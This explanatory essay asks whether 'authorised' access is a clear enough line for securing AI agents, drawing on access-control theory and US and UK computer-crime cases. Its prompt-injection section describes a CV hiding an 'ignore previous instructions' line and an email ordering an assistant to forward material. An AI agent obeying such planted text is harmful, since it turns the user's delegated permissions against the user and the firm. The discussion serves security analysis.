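# Is the line between authorised and unauthorised access clear enough to secure AI systems?

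## What it means for access to be authorised

In computer security, authorisation is the decision whether a person or program may do what it asks to do, such as read a file or send a payment. Much of security engineering aims to let authorised requests through and stop the rest. The main anti-hacking statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), draws the same distinction by prohibiting certain kinds of access "without authorization". AI agents, which are programs built on language models that read mail, run code and move money for their users, make this distinction harder to apply. An agent usually works with permissions that somebody properly gave it, so deciding which uses of those permissions are authorised is often harder than keeping the agent out. Whether the word "authorised" is precise enough for this depends on what it means, and people use it in at least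 three senses.

### Authentication, policy and mechanism

A standard picture of access control, from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is a wall around each thing that needs protection, with a guard at a door in the wall. The guard has to establish who or what is making a request (authentication), usually by matching something the guard knows against something the requester has, such as a password. The guard also has to decide whether that person or program may do what it requests (authorisation). A bank's website authenticates a customer once, at login, but has to authorise each thing the customer tries to do, allowing them to see their own balance but not a neighbour's. Some systems give complete access to anyone who logs in successfully, though most need finer control, according to *Access Control Policy and Implementation Guides*,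 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. A thief who types a stolen password defeats authentication even if every permission is correct, and an employee whom the system identifies correctly may hold permissions that nobody meant to give.

What the guard enforces may also differ from what the organisation intended. *An Overview of Computer Security* (2004), a textbook chapter by Matt Bishop, defines a policy as a statement of what people may and may not do, and a mechanism as a method, tool or procedure that enforces the policy. In Bishop's example, a university forbids students to copy each other's homework files. Anna leaves her files unprotected and Bill copies them. Bill broke the policy even though the mechanism did not stop him, and Anna's carelessness did not give him permission. Bishop also considers a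 student who looks through another student's directory but copies nothing. The policy is written in ordinary English and does not settle whether this is a violation, which depends on local custom, regulations and law.

Organisations often do not know what their own mechanisms enforce. In *Your Security Policy is What??*, Bishop and Peisert describe an institution that bans unencrypted connections but whose servers still accept them. An auditor might test a sample of machines, find that they all refuse the banned connections, and miss the line in their configuration files that will turn the service on at the next restart. Even exact enforcement can leave a system vulnerable if the policy itself is faulty. NIST's *Special Publication 800-192* lists faulty policies, along with misconfigurations and software flaws, as a source of serious vulnerabilities.

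### The access matrix

A table can show everything that a mechanism permits at a given moment. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called it the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a person or program that makes requests) and a column for each object (a file, a mailbox, a service), and each cell lists the actions that the subject may take on the object. For a small firm it might look like this:

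| | Mailbox | Ledger | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bookkeeper** | read, send | read, write | view, pay |
| **Auditor** | none | read | view |
| **Backup program** | read | read | none |

A real matrix is very large and most of its cells are empty, so storing it whole would waste memory. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, in *Access Control*, describe the usual ways of storing it in pieces. A system that stores the matrix by column attaches an access list to each object:

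- Mailbox: bookkeeper (read, send); backup program (read)
- Ledger: bookkeeper (read, write); auditor (read); backup program (read)
- Payment system: bookkeeper (view, pay); auditor (view)

A system that stores it by row gives each subject a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, rather like a ticket:

- Bookkeeper: mailbox (read, send); ledger (read, write); payment system (view, pay)
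- Auditor: ledger (read); payment system (view)
- Backup program: mailbox (read); ledger (read)

Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions, but they make different questions easy to answer. The payment system's access list shows at once who can pay, whereas finding everything the auditor can reach means going through every list in the firm. With capabilities, the reverse is true. A subject need only present the right capability, which saves repeated logins across a network. But an outsider who copies a capability may be able to reuse it, and an administrator has trouble cancelling those already issued. The capability-based computers of the 1970s did not succeed commercially, and modern operating systems typically use access lists, sometimes in a much shortened form. Traditional Unix keeps nine bits for each file: read, write and execute permissions for the file's owner,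 for one group of users, and for everybody else.

The matrix changes over time, because owners grant and withdraw permissions and some subjects may pass theirs on. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever access file X. To answer this, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every possible set of rules. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati explain that the difficulty is the same as in the halting problem, the classic example of a question no algorithm can settle. An algorithm can give the answer under some restrictions, for instance if the number of subjects and objects is bounded. So even the narrow technical question of what the controls might one day allow has a reliable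 answer only where designers have kept the rules simple.

Many systems check a program's requests against the permissions of the user who started it, so a malicious program that the bookkeeper runs by mistake can do whatever the bookkeeper can. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compare it with the military rule of "need-to-know". In practice, programmers commonly grant excess authority so that their software works, according to *The Structure of Authority* (2005). Administrators also often cannot specify and maintain permissions as narrow as a job requires, and employees can abuse the extra access, as Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2008) point out in *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*.

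### Three senses of "authorised"

Saltzer and Schroeder define "authorise" and "unauthorised" by different standards. In their glossary, to authorise somebody is to grant them access. But they call an act unauthorised when it goes against the desire of the person who controls the information, and say it may also go against the constraints the system enforces. By these definitions, a person who has been granted access can still use it in an unauthorised way. They were aware of this difficulty, and write that the biggest complication of shared, remotely accessed computers is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

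It helps to separate three senses. An action is *allowed by the controls* if the system, as built and configured, lets it through. It is *allowed by the rules* if a law, contract, policy or instruction permits it. It is *wanted by the owner* if whoever is entitled to decide would approve the action if asked. Most of the time the three agree. There are six ways in which they can disagree:

| Everyday case | Allowed by the controls | Allowed by the rules | Wanted by the owner |
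|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee logs in through an account that everyone forgot to close | Yes | No | No |
| A slip in the settings locks an employee out of files she needs for her job | No | Yes | Yes |
| A secretary uses a sick colleague's password to get an urgent report out, despite a ban on sharing passwords, and the director would have agreed | Yes | No | Yes |
| A salesman about to join a competitor downloads the customer list, which company policy lets all sales staff do | Yes | Yes | No |
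| A supplier tries to check stock levels, as its contract entitles it to do until June, but the firm has quarrelled with it and closed its account in May | No | Yes | No |
| In an emergency a doctor tries to open a record from another ward, which hospital policy and the software both forbid, and the hospital's director would have agreed | No | No | Yes |

An employee who is wrongly locked out will complain the same morning, while a forgotten account may stay open for years. Because of this difference, Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system should refuse access by default and list what it permits. Mistakes then tend to appear as refusals, which people notice quickly. A system that lists what it forbids tends to fail by letting people in.

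Some of the disagreement comes from the limits of what a computer can detect. Bishop and colleagues imagine a policy under which Yasmin may read medical records to treat patients. The computer recognises only accounts and actions, so it enforces a simpler policy, that the account "yasmin" may read medical records. It cannot detect that Yasmin intends to sell the contents to insurance companies, or that Xander has found her password taped to her monitor. Their analysis has four layers, from top to bottom: an ideal policy that takes account of person and purpose, the policies a system could express, the policy an administrator configured, and what the running machine permits, flaws included. "Allowed by the controls" belongs at the bottom, and on a literal reading it covers even a break-in through a software bug. "Wanted by the owner" comes close to the top, although the ideal policy assumes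 complete knowledge and a real owner may be undecided. Written rules have no layer of their own, but like controls, they can differ from what the owner wants.

### AI agents and prompt injection

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges. In recent work on security, it mostly means a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, adds that agents act with limited human supervision. Some agents serve a fixed purpose, such as changing airline bookings, and have only the tools for it, while others take on almost any task and have a broad range of tools.

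*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model receives its context, which is text containing its instructions and whatever it has gathered so far. It then produces a tool call, which names an operation (reading a file, sending an email, transferring funds) and supplies the details. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance, and anything a tool returns can affect which tool the model picks next. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that agents increasingly keep a memory between sessions, so a harmful piece of text can keep having effects long after the agent first read it.

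This way of working makes permission harder to specify. The user typically states a goal and leaves the steps to the agent, and permission for one route to the goal need not cover another. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that prepares a report from records it is permitted to read. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but only the second discloses the records to anyone else. Zhou and Zhang also warn against inferring permission from a tool's availability, which shows only what an agent can invoke. Leaving the steps to the agent also makes least privilege awkward to apply. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

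The other difficulty is that instructions reach the model through the same channel as the material it works on. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an assistant that handles email automatically receives a message that addresses it as "Assistant" and orders it to forward material. Neither attacker has to break in, because anyone may send a CV or an email.

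A related flaw in older software, called SQL injection, lets text that a visitor types into a web form run as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that it is never interpreted as an instruction. David C argues that current language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it and enforce no boundary between instructions and data in that text. David C therefore treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program with legitimate permissions to use them on the outsider's behalf. Developers can train models to favour genuine instructions and can mark outside text as data, but on this account these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

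### An assistant that summarises invoices

Suppose the small firm in the access matrix adds an AI assistant. The assistant can read and send mail from the firm's mailbox, and view and make payments in the payment system. Its row in the matrix would look like the bookkeeper's, except that it would have no access to the ledger. The bookkeeper asks it to summarise the invoices that came in this week.

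The assistant has four principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf a program acts or whose permission it needs. The bookkeeper is the user and sets the task. The firm is the deploying company, which chose the assistant's tools, gave it delegated credentials and may have written standing instructions for it. The model provider trained the language model, runs it and sets terms for its use. A bank owns and operates the payment system that the assistant connects to, and sets its own conditions for anyone who connects. The suppliers who send the invoices are not principals because they have no authority over the assistant, but they write much of what it reads. Any stranger who knows the firm's email address can also send text that the assistant will read.

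### Three views and four questions

Three views compete over how to draw the line for a system like this. One is that an action is authorised when the system's controls allow it, so that anyone who wants a limit has to build it. Another is that authorisation depends on the owner's purposes and wishes, whatever the controls happen to let through. According to the remaining view, the security of AI agents should not rest on sorting individual actions into authorised and unauthorised, because steps that are each permissible can add up to harm. The disagreement comes down to four questions:

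1. Whose permission counts when the user, the deploying company, the model provider and the owner of the system reached want different things?
2. Can anyone write the permission down before the agent acts, when the agent itself works out the steps?
3. Do AI agents recognise the limits of what they may do, and do they keep to them?
4. What do designs that rely less on the distinction achieve, and what do they cost?

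## The case that access is authorised when the system's controls allow it

On this view, an agent is authorised to do whatever the system's controls allow. If the payment system in the small firm accepts a payment from the AI assistant, the assistant had authority to make it. If the firm dislikes that, it should remove "pay" from the assistant's row in the access matrix. Proponents accept that owners have wishes and that contracts bind, but they argue that it is unwise to rely on a limit nobody has built. A machine can check a limit in code on every request, an auditor can read it, and anyone subject to it can find out where it lies before crossing it. None of this is true of an owner's unstated wish, or of a policy document that few employees have opened.

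### The reference monitor

The engineering version of this view comes from Anderson's (1972) report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. It described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempted access by a subject to an object against the recorded permissions. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* distinguishes the reference monitor from the protection system, which specifies who may do what and includes the access matrix.

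Anderson set three requirements for the guard:

- **Always invoked.** Every access has to go through the monitor. If the firm's payment system checks permissions on its web page but not on the file of payments it processes overnight, anyone who can write to that file can pay.
- **Tamper-proof.** Nobody may alter the monitor or its records without permission. An assistant that can edit the list of its own permissions has, in effect, all of them.
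- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test the monitor completely. A very large one will probably contain errors that nobody has found, and then its decisions may not match the recorded permissions.

If a monitor meets all three requirements, it allows exactly the accesses that the record permits, and an auditor can read the record to learn what the system allows at that moment. Meeting all three is hard. Microsoft designed Windows NT with a reference monitor, but it is unclear whether anyone independent has ever verified that the monitor has the required properties.

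Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to test exhaustively rules out using a language model to monitor its own actions, since nobody can test how a model will respond to every possible text. By this standard, a $500 limit in the payment system could be a control, but an instruction telling the assistant never to pay more than $500 is not. Even a perfect monitor, though, would admit a former employee if everyone forgot to close their account.

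### Kerr's distinction between code and contract

The legal version of the view is mostly the work of Orin Kerr, an American law professor. By 2003 the US federal government, all fifty states and more than forty other countries had banned unauthorised access to computers, but *Cybercrime's Scope* (Kerr, 2003) found that nobody seemed to know what the bans covered. Some courts had read them very broadly. In one case an employee emailed trade secrets to a competitor before leaving to work there, and a federal court accepted that his authorisation had ended when he began to act for the competitor. On that reasoning, whether an employee's use of the office computer is lawful depends on their motive.

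Kerr distinguishes two ways an owner can limit what users do. An owner who regulates by code gives each user an account with certain privileges, and a user who wants more has to trick the computer. An owner who regulates by contract makes users promise to follow rules, such as a website's terms of service. Kerr compares the first to a locked door and the second to an open door with a sign telling strangers to keep out. He proposes that only getting round a restriction in code should count as access "without authorization". He defines "access" very broadly, as sending any command that the computer carries out, so whether a use is an offence depends on whether it was authorised.

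Kerr's main argument is that if breaking an owner's terms makes access unauthorised, every computer owner can decide what is criminal, although users routinely ignore the terms they agree to. If a website's owner announced that only right-handed people may visit, a left-handed visitor might be committing a crime. An owner could even publish a page, announce that nobody may look at it, and report everyone who does. Kerr also sees a difference in harm. Someone who breaks the terms of service has seen what the computer let them see, under conditions the owner did not want, whereas someone who breaks in has invaded a closed space. Contract law can deal with the broken promise. Protecting only those who put up barriers also encourages people to use passwords, which work better than notices.

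Kerr finds support in the way criminal law treats consent obtained by deception. A man who borrows a car for a few minutes and keeps it for hours is not guilty of taking it without consent, because the owner did agree to let him drive it. Consent fails only if the deception is about the act itself. Kerr likens a breach of terms to the borrowed car, whereas someone who logs in with a stolen password never had consent to enter. He concedes that the comparison does not settle every case. When a seventeen-year-old clicks a button to confirm being eighteen, the site's owner can be said to have consented to the visit because of a lie, or to have consented only to visits by adults. Kerr accepts that how narrowly to describe the act is a policy choice. Some barriers also fall between code and contract, such as a login page that accepts any password.

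### *Van Buren* and the gates

As part of an FBI sting, Andrew Albo offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, around $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Albo claimed he wanted to know whether a woman he had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid credentials, although he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the CFAA of exceeding his authorised access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

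In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the system's controls allowed the defendant's search but his department's rules forbade it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. The statute he was convicted under covers someone who enters a computer with authorisation and obtains information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The majority took "so" to refer back to using a computer that one may access. An employee who may open Folder Y therefore commits no offence under this clause by taking a file from it, whatever the reason, but does commit one by taking a file from Folder X, which is closed to them. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given area within it.

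The majority's reasons overlap with Kerr's. On the government's reading, an employee who sends a personal email from a work computer against company policy would commit a crime. Liability would also depend on how an employer phrased its rules. By the government's own account, a police officer would violate the statute by breaking a rule against using a database for private purposes, but not by breaking a rule against using information from it for private purposes, even though the conduct might be the same. The original 1984 law expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorised purposes, but Congress removed that wording in 1986.

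Justice Thomas, in dissent, argued that whether a gate is open can depend on the circumstances. For example, an employer may let an employee log in from home but forbid it during a trip to a country with untrustworthy networks. He also thought the majority's test gave strange results. An employee who deletes every file minutes before resigning would escape liability if each deletion would have been allowed in some situation. An employee who plays solitaire would be a criminal if the employer had banned all access to the "games" folder. The solitaire example works only if a purely written ban can close a gate, and on Kerr's version of the test it cannot. The deletion example is a more serious problem for the view that controls decide authorisation, because the controls did let the employee in. Anyone who holds that view has to rely on other laws or tighter permissions to deal with such cases.

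In footnote 8, the majority declined to decide whether its gate test depends only on technological limits or also on limits in contracts and policies. Yet footnote 9 connects the test to authentication, and an analysis in Lawfare notes that the two footnotes seem to conflict. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it remains uncertain whether a cease-and-desist letter or terms of service can close a gate, but predicts that courts will read the metaphor narrowly. *Van Buren* therefore rules out motive as the test for this clause but does not fully adopt the view that a system's controls determine authorisation.

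### Public pages

Some systems are open to everyone. The company hiQ used software to collect data from public LinkedIn profiles, which it analysed for large employers. LinkedIn sent a letter ordering it to stop and took technical measures to block it. If the letter withdrew authorisation, any further collection broke the CFAA. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished three kinds of computer system: those open to the public, where nobody needs permission; those that require authorisation and have given it; and those that require authorisation and have not given it. It placed public profiles in the first group. The judges reasoned that when access is open to everyone, shutting out one visitor is a ban and does not make that visitor's access "without authorization". They also relied on a 1984 congressional report that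 compared the offence to breaking and entering.

The ruling came at a preliminary stage, so the court decided only that hiQ had raised a serious question about the statute's meaning. The facts of the case support Kerr's worry about giving owners too much power. LinkedIn sent its letter within a month of its chief executive announcing plans for a product somewhat like one of hiQ's. But the ruling also leaves an owner in LinkedIn's position with an awkward choice between keeping its pages open without the statute's protection and making everybody log in. Even a technical block against one visitor may not count as a gate on this reasoning, because the court looked at whether the public in general needs permission. Where a site does require a login, it can still be unclear whether access is authorised when an AI agent uses its user's password and the site's owner objects, as in Amazon's suit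 against Perplexity.

### Flaws and intended functions

The view is hardest to defend when the controls contain a flaw. Suppose a programming error makes a web server answer a malformed request with the administrator's private files. The server, as built, has allowed the request, but nearly everyone would still call this a break-in.

Kerr describes a common attack of this kind, the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, and the attacker sends more than fits. The excess overwrites part of the program, and the computer runs the attacker's text as if it were the program's own code. The computer never blocks the input. If access is authorised whenever the computer allows it, then this attack and every other successful attack are authorised.

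An early internet case supplied a repair. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. It spread in four ways:

- through an error in a widely used mail program, Sendmail;
- through an error in "finger", a program that gives out limited information about a computer's users;
- through a feature that let a user of one computer use another without a password;
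- by guessing passwords.

Morris had tried to limit the copying by having the worm check whether each computer already had a copy. He feared that administrators would make their machines falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported a copy. That was far too often, and computers around the country crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

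Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorised access. His accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley entitled him to send mail to other computers on the network and to query their users. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The court pointed out that he had not sent mail or looked up users. He had found holes in the programs for doing so, and had not used either program in any way related to its "intended function". Kerr adopts this test. Under his definition, a person gets round a restriction in code either by posing as another user or by using a program contrary to its intended function. The malformed request now counts as unauthorised, because a web server's intended function is to supply the pages its operator has published, not the administrator's files.

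The repair raises the question of whose intention counts. The worm attacked the mail program through a debugging mode, in which a message could name a program as its recipient and the computer would run that program on the message's text. MIT's *Sendmail Debug Mode* repeats a rumour that the mail program's author added this feature deliberately, to get round the security on a machine he was using for tests. If so, the worm used the feature much as he meant it to work. But this use went well beyond the design of the internet's mail protocol, and the people running the computers presumably did not want strangers to start programs on them. The programmer, the protocol's designers and the machine's operator could therefore give three different answers about what use was intended.

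Kerr's answer is to define a program's function objectively, by how the program and its documentation describe it, whatever anyone privately intended. He traces the test to social norms among computer users, who understand that they may use a program for its ordinary function but may not exploit its weaknesses, and he returned to such norms in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). The test excludes an owner's private wishes, so LinkedIn could not make a public page unauthorised for hiQ merely by disliking hiQ. But it still depends on the program's purpose, and therefore on the shared expectations of the people who run and use such programs.

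That removes part of the view's appeal. A visitor can still learn roughly where the line is from the documentation, but no machine can check it, since a monitor that could identify the malformed request as misuse would have refused it. People have to judge afterwards, and the judges in Morris's case acknowledged that some uses of the two programs might fall into a "nebulous area". They also agreed that the jury had needed no definition of "authorization", because the word is in common use, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that code draws the line.

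### A guessable web address

The case of Andrew Auernheimer lies near the boundary between authorised and unauthorised access. In 2010 AT&T was the only company providing mobile data for the first iPad. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Andrew Auernheimer*, AT&T's website filled in customers' email addresses on the login page, identifying them by a serial number from the iPad's SIM card that appeared in the page's web address. Daniel Spitler discovered that changing the number brought up another customer's email address. A script then tried many numbers and collected the results, and Auernheimer told the press. According to *United States v. Andrew Auernheimer* by the EFF, a digital-rights group that helped to defend him, a federal court in New Jersey convicted him under the CFAA and sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

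On the literal view, the access was authorised because the server answered every request. The *Van Buren* test came later, but it would probably favour Auernheimer if a gate has to involve a password or something like it. The intended-function test is harder to apply. The server's function could be to return whatever page is at the requested address, which is all the script requested. But the feature could also be seen as a way to recognise a customer's own iPad, in which case sending someone else's number was a way of posing as that customer. The worm's password guessing looks similar, since it also tried one string after another until a computer responded. A password differs from a serial number in a web address largely because people share an understanding that a password is a lock. An AI agent that changes a number in a web address to find a missing invoice would raise the same question.

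Both sides based their arguments on code, with the prosecutors arguing that the two men had violated code-based restrictions. Kerr joined the defence and is named on the cover of the *Appellant's Opening Brief* by Ekeland, Jaffe and colleagues. In the District of New Jersey's *USA v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2012), the trial judge refused to dismiss the charges. An appeals court threw out the conviction in April 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, according to *Third Circuit Vacates Andrew Auernheimer's CFAA Conviction* (2014) by the Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief on his side. In a footnote about New Jersey's own computer-crime law, the appeals court said the trial had produced no evidence that the script breached a password gate or any other code-based barrier. The script had collected information that AT&T published unintentionally. The footnote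 tends to support Auernheimer but was not a ruling on the question, so the case did not settle which side had applied the code-based test correctly.

### What the controls might come to allow

Another problem arises even if the controls have no flaws. One look at the matrix shows whether the assistant may make a payment now, but *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no general method can determine which users or programs might later gain a permission.

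Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a short list of operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that did not contain it before. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, starting matrix and right, whether the matrix is safe for that right.

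The proof turns the matrix into a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Whether such a machine will ever reach its final state is a form of the halting problem. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman imitate the machine as follows:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the matrix, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
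2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject at the machine's present position.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and moves the state to a neighbouring subject. If the machine runs past the last subject, a command creates a new one.

The right that stands for the final state can then appear in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a system is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

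Strictly, the theorem is about whether a right can appear in any new cell, not whether it can reach a particular person. A small addition covers that question too. If O'Hara has a mark that nobody else has, and a new command gives the marked subject the right to read file X once the final state appears, then O'Hara can obtain the right only if the machine reaches its final state. The original paper used a different step to get from the general question to one about a particular object. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that step faulty and replaced it with one that works, showing that the narrower question is also undecidable.

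A reference monitor can still check the next request, but the theorem limits what an owner can know in advance about later ones. Harrison and colleagues also point out that an owner can usually pass on rights to their own files, so almost every system would fail a literal safety test. They therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before running the test. The matrix does not record whom the owner trusts, so someone must judge that separately before the test can give a useful answer about the controls.

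Defenders of the view can reply that nobody needs one algorithm for every system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman compare the problem to one in programming languages, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet designers write languages with grammars they can prove unambiguous. It is hard to find restrictions that leave a system useful. Safety is decidable if each command performs only one operation, but then a program cannot create a file and become its owner in a single step, and the three call such systems unrealistic. Safety is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, though the computation may take impractically long. Banning the removal of rights does not make safety decidable, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

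A better restriction appeared in the same year. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* records that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which an algorithm can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size. Their approach, which became known as the take-grant model, represents subjects and objects as points in a network, with arrows showing who holds which rights over what. The arrows can change in only four ways. A subject with the "take" right over another point may copy any right that point holds. A subject with the "grant" right over a point may give it any right of its own. Subjects may also create new points and give up rights.

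Rights can still spread further than the arrows appear to allow. Suppose the bookkeeper can take rights from the assistant, but the assistant can take nothing from the bookkeeper. The assistant can still acquire the bookkeeper's right to make payments if the two cooperate. The assistant creates a folder over which it holds both "take" and "grant" rights. The bookkeeper takes the "grant" right over the folder from the assistant and uses it to put the payment right into the folder. The assistant then takes the payment right out. In a network made up only of subjects, a right can reach anyone connected to its holder by a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows, whichever way the arrows point, as long as everyone along the chain cooperates. An algorithm can find such chains quickly. But the firm has to confine itself to the four rules, and in a well-connected network the right can often reach almost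 everyone.

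## The case that authorisation depends on purpose and on the owner's wishes

An insider with valid credentials can do serious harm without bypassing any controls. If the controls define authorisation, an employee who robs the firm this way may be guilty of theft or fraud, but their access was authorised throughout. According to the rival view, administrators set permissions to carry out what the owner wants, but the permissions only approximate it, so the owner's purpose should decide where the two differ.

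The ordinary word "misconfigured" supports this view. When people call a forgotten account a mistake, they are comparing the settings with what the firm wanted. Kerr's test of "intended function" relies on a similar comparison. Administrators would call a former employee's login an intrusion, though a defender of the controls could reply that the badly configured system authorised it and the owner only regretted it later. Better settings would narrow the gap between what the controls allow and what the owner wants, but they would not close it, because a computer cannot detect why someone opens a file, as in the example of Yasmin and the medical records.

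### Shop doors and borrowed keys

Kerr himself supplied much of the argument in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, thirteen years after he proposed that only restrictions in code should count. He points out that laws against physical trespass barely define it. New York's law forbids people to enter premises "unlawfully", which it explains as entering when "not licensed or privileged to do so". People still know when they may walk into a building, because they share expectations about three things:

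- **The kind of space.** Strangers stay out of a private home unless someone invites them. They may try the door of a flower shop on a weekday afternoon and look around if it is unlocked, but may not go into a back room marked "Employees Only".
- **The means of entry.** An unlocked front door invites customers into the shop. An open window does not, because people understand that windows are for light.
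- **The context.** Someone who finds a lost key in the street may not use it, because the owner never gave it to them. If an owner hands over a key with limits on its use, those limits govern.

In one of Kerr's cases, purpose alone made an entry trespass. An employer gave an employee a house key for feeding the pets, and the employee used it to enter for another reason, which an Oregon court held in 1968 was trespass. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), where police had walked a drug-sniffing dog up to a suspect's front door. By custom any visitor may walk up the path, knock and wait briefly, but the Court held that this custom does not cover coming to conduct a search. Some courts have also treated entry to a home by trickery as trespass, which fits badly with Kerr's earlier comparison between breaking a website's terms and keeping a borrowed car too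 long.

Kerr does not conclude that an owner's wishes settle the matter online. He argues that expectations about computers are too new and disputed to settle it, so judges have to choose the rule that would work best. He now thinks his old test, which asked whether someone had got round a restriction in code, was vague, and he replaces it with a test based on authentication. Under this test, access is unauthorised if the owner requires users to prove who they are and the person gaining access is neither the authenticated user nor someone acting for that user. He compares a website's terms of use to the small print on a baseball ticket, which may limit a spectator's right to sue but does not make the spectator a trespasser.

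When access requires a login, authorisation depends on purpose. A person who borrows a password is authorised only while acting on the account holder's behalf, so a successful login does not prove that the access is authorised. AI agents usually work with credentials borrowed in this way.

### Consent under the UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law defines unauthorised access in terms of consent. Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and do not have consent to that kind of access from anyone who is. The definition does not mention passwords or barriers. In the small firm, the director controls access to the ledger and has agreed that the auditor may read it. If a mistake in the settings also lets the auditor change entries, changing them is still unauthorised,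 because the director consented only to reading.

It is harder to say whether the same search, run for a different reason, is a different kind of access. *The Computer Misuse Act 1990* (MacEwan, 2008) describes how a married couple, both police officers, six times asked operators of the Police National Computer for information they wanted for private purposes, knowing that the police commissioner had restricted the computer to police work. The summary *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another* adds that they asked about the ownership and registration of two cars. The operator had to find out and log the reason for a request, and the officers gave a false one.

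In 1997 the Divisional Court held that the officers had committed no offence under the Act. It reasoned that the Act was meant to stop people from breaking into computers, and that someone generally entitled to use a computer does not breach it by extracting data for an unauthorised purpose. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Van Buren*. The legal scholar J.C. Smith, quoted by MacEwan, argued the opposite by analogy. If I let you into my study to read my books, and you go in to drink my sherry, your entry is surely unauthorised.

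The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, returned to the question in 1999, in a case reported in SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999). American Express employed a credit analyst in Florida to work on the accounts of customers who owed it money, but its software also let her open accounts that nobody had told her to work on. She opened them and passed on information that her accomplices used to forge credit cards and obtain large sums. The United States asked the UK to extradite Allison, an alleged accomplice. A magistrate followed *Bignell* and refused to send him for extradition on the unauthorised access charges.

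The Lords held that the magistrate had misread the Act. Section 17 refers to kinds of access, but the lower courts had treated it as referring to kinds of data. Permission to open one customer's account does not extend to another's, even if the accounts are similar. The analyst's access was unauthorised because, as she knew, nobody entitled to permit access to those accounts had done so.

*Allison* clearly rejects the idea that software controls determine what is authorised, since the analyst's access was unauthorised even though the software allowed it. But it does not make purpose the test. Her limit concerned which accounts she could open, and American Express could have written that into an access matrix. The police officers, by contrast, broke a limit on their reasons for requesting searches. The Lords thought the result in their case "probably right" because the operator who ran the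 searches had authority to answer requests made in proper form.

MacEwan finds this unconvincing. The operators did not know the real reason for the requests, so he thinks the law should treat the searches as the officers' own. Otherwise an officer could avoid committing an offence by deceiving a colleague into running an improper search instead of running it personally. An AI assistant is in the operator's position when an employee gives it a false reason for fetching a colleague's file, and it would be strange if the lie made the access authorised.

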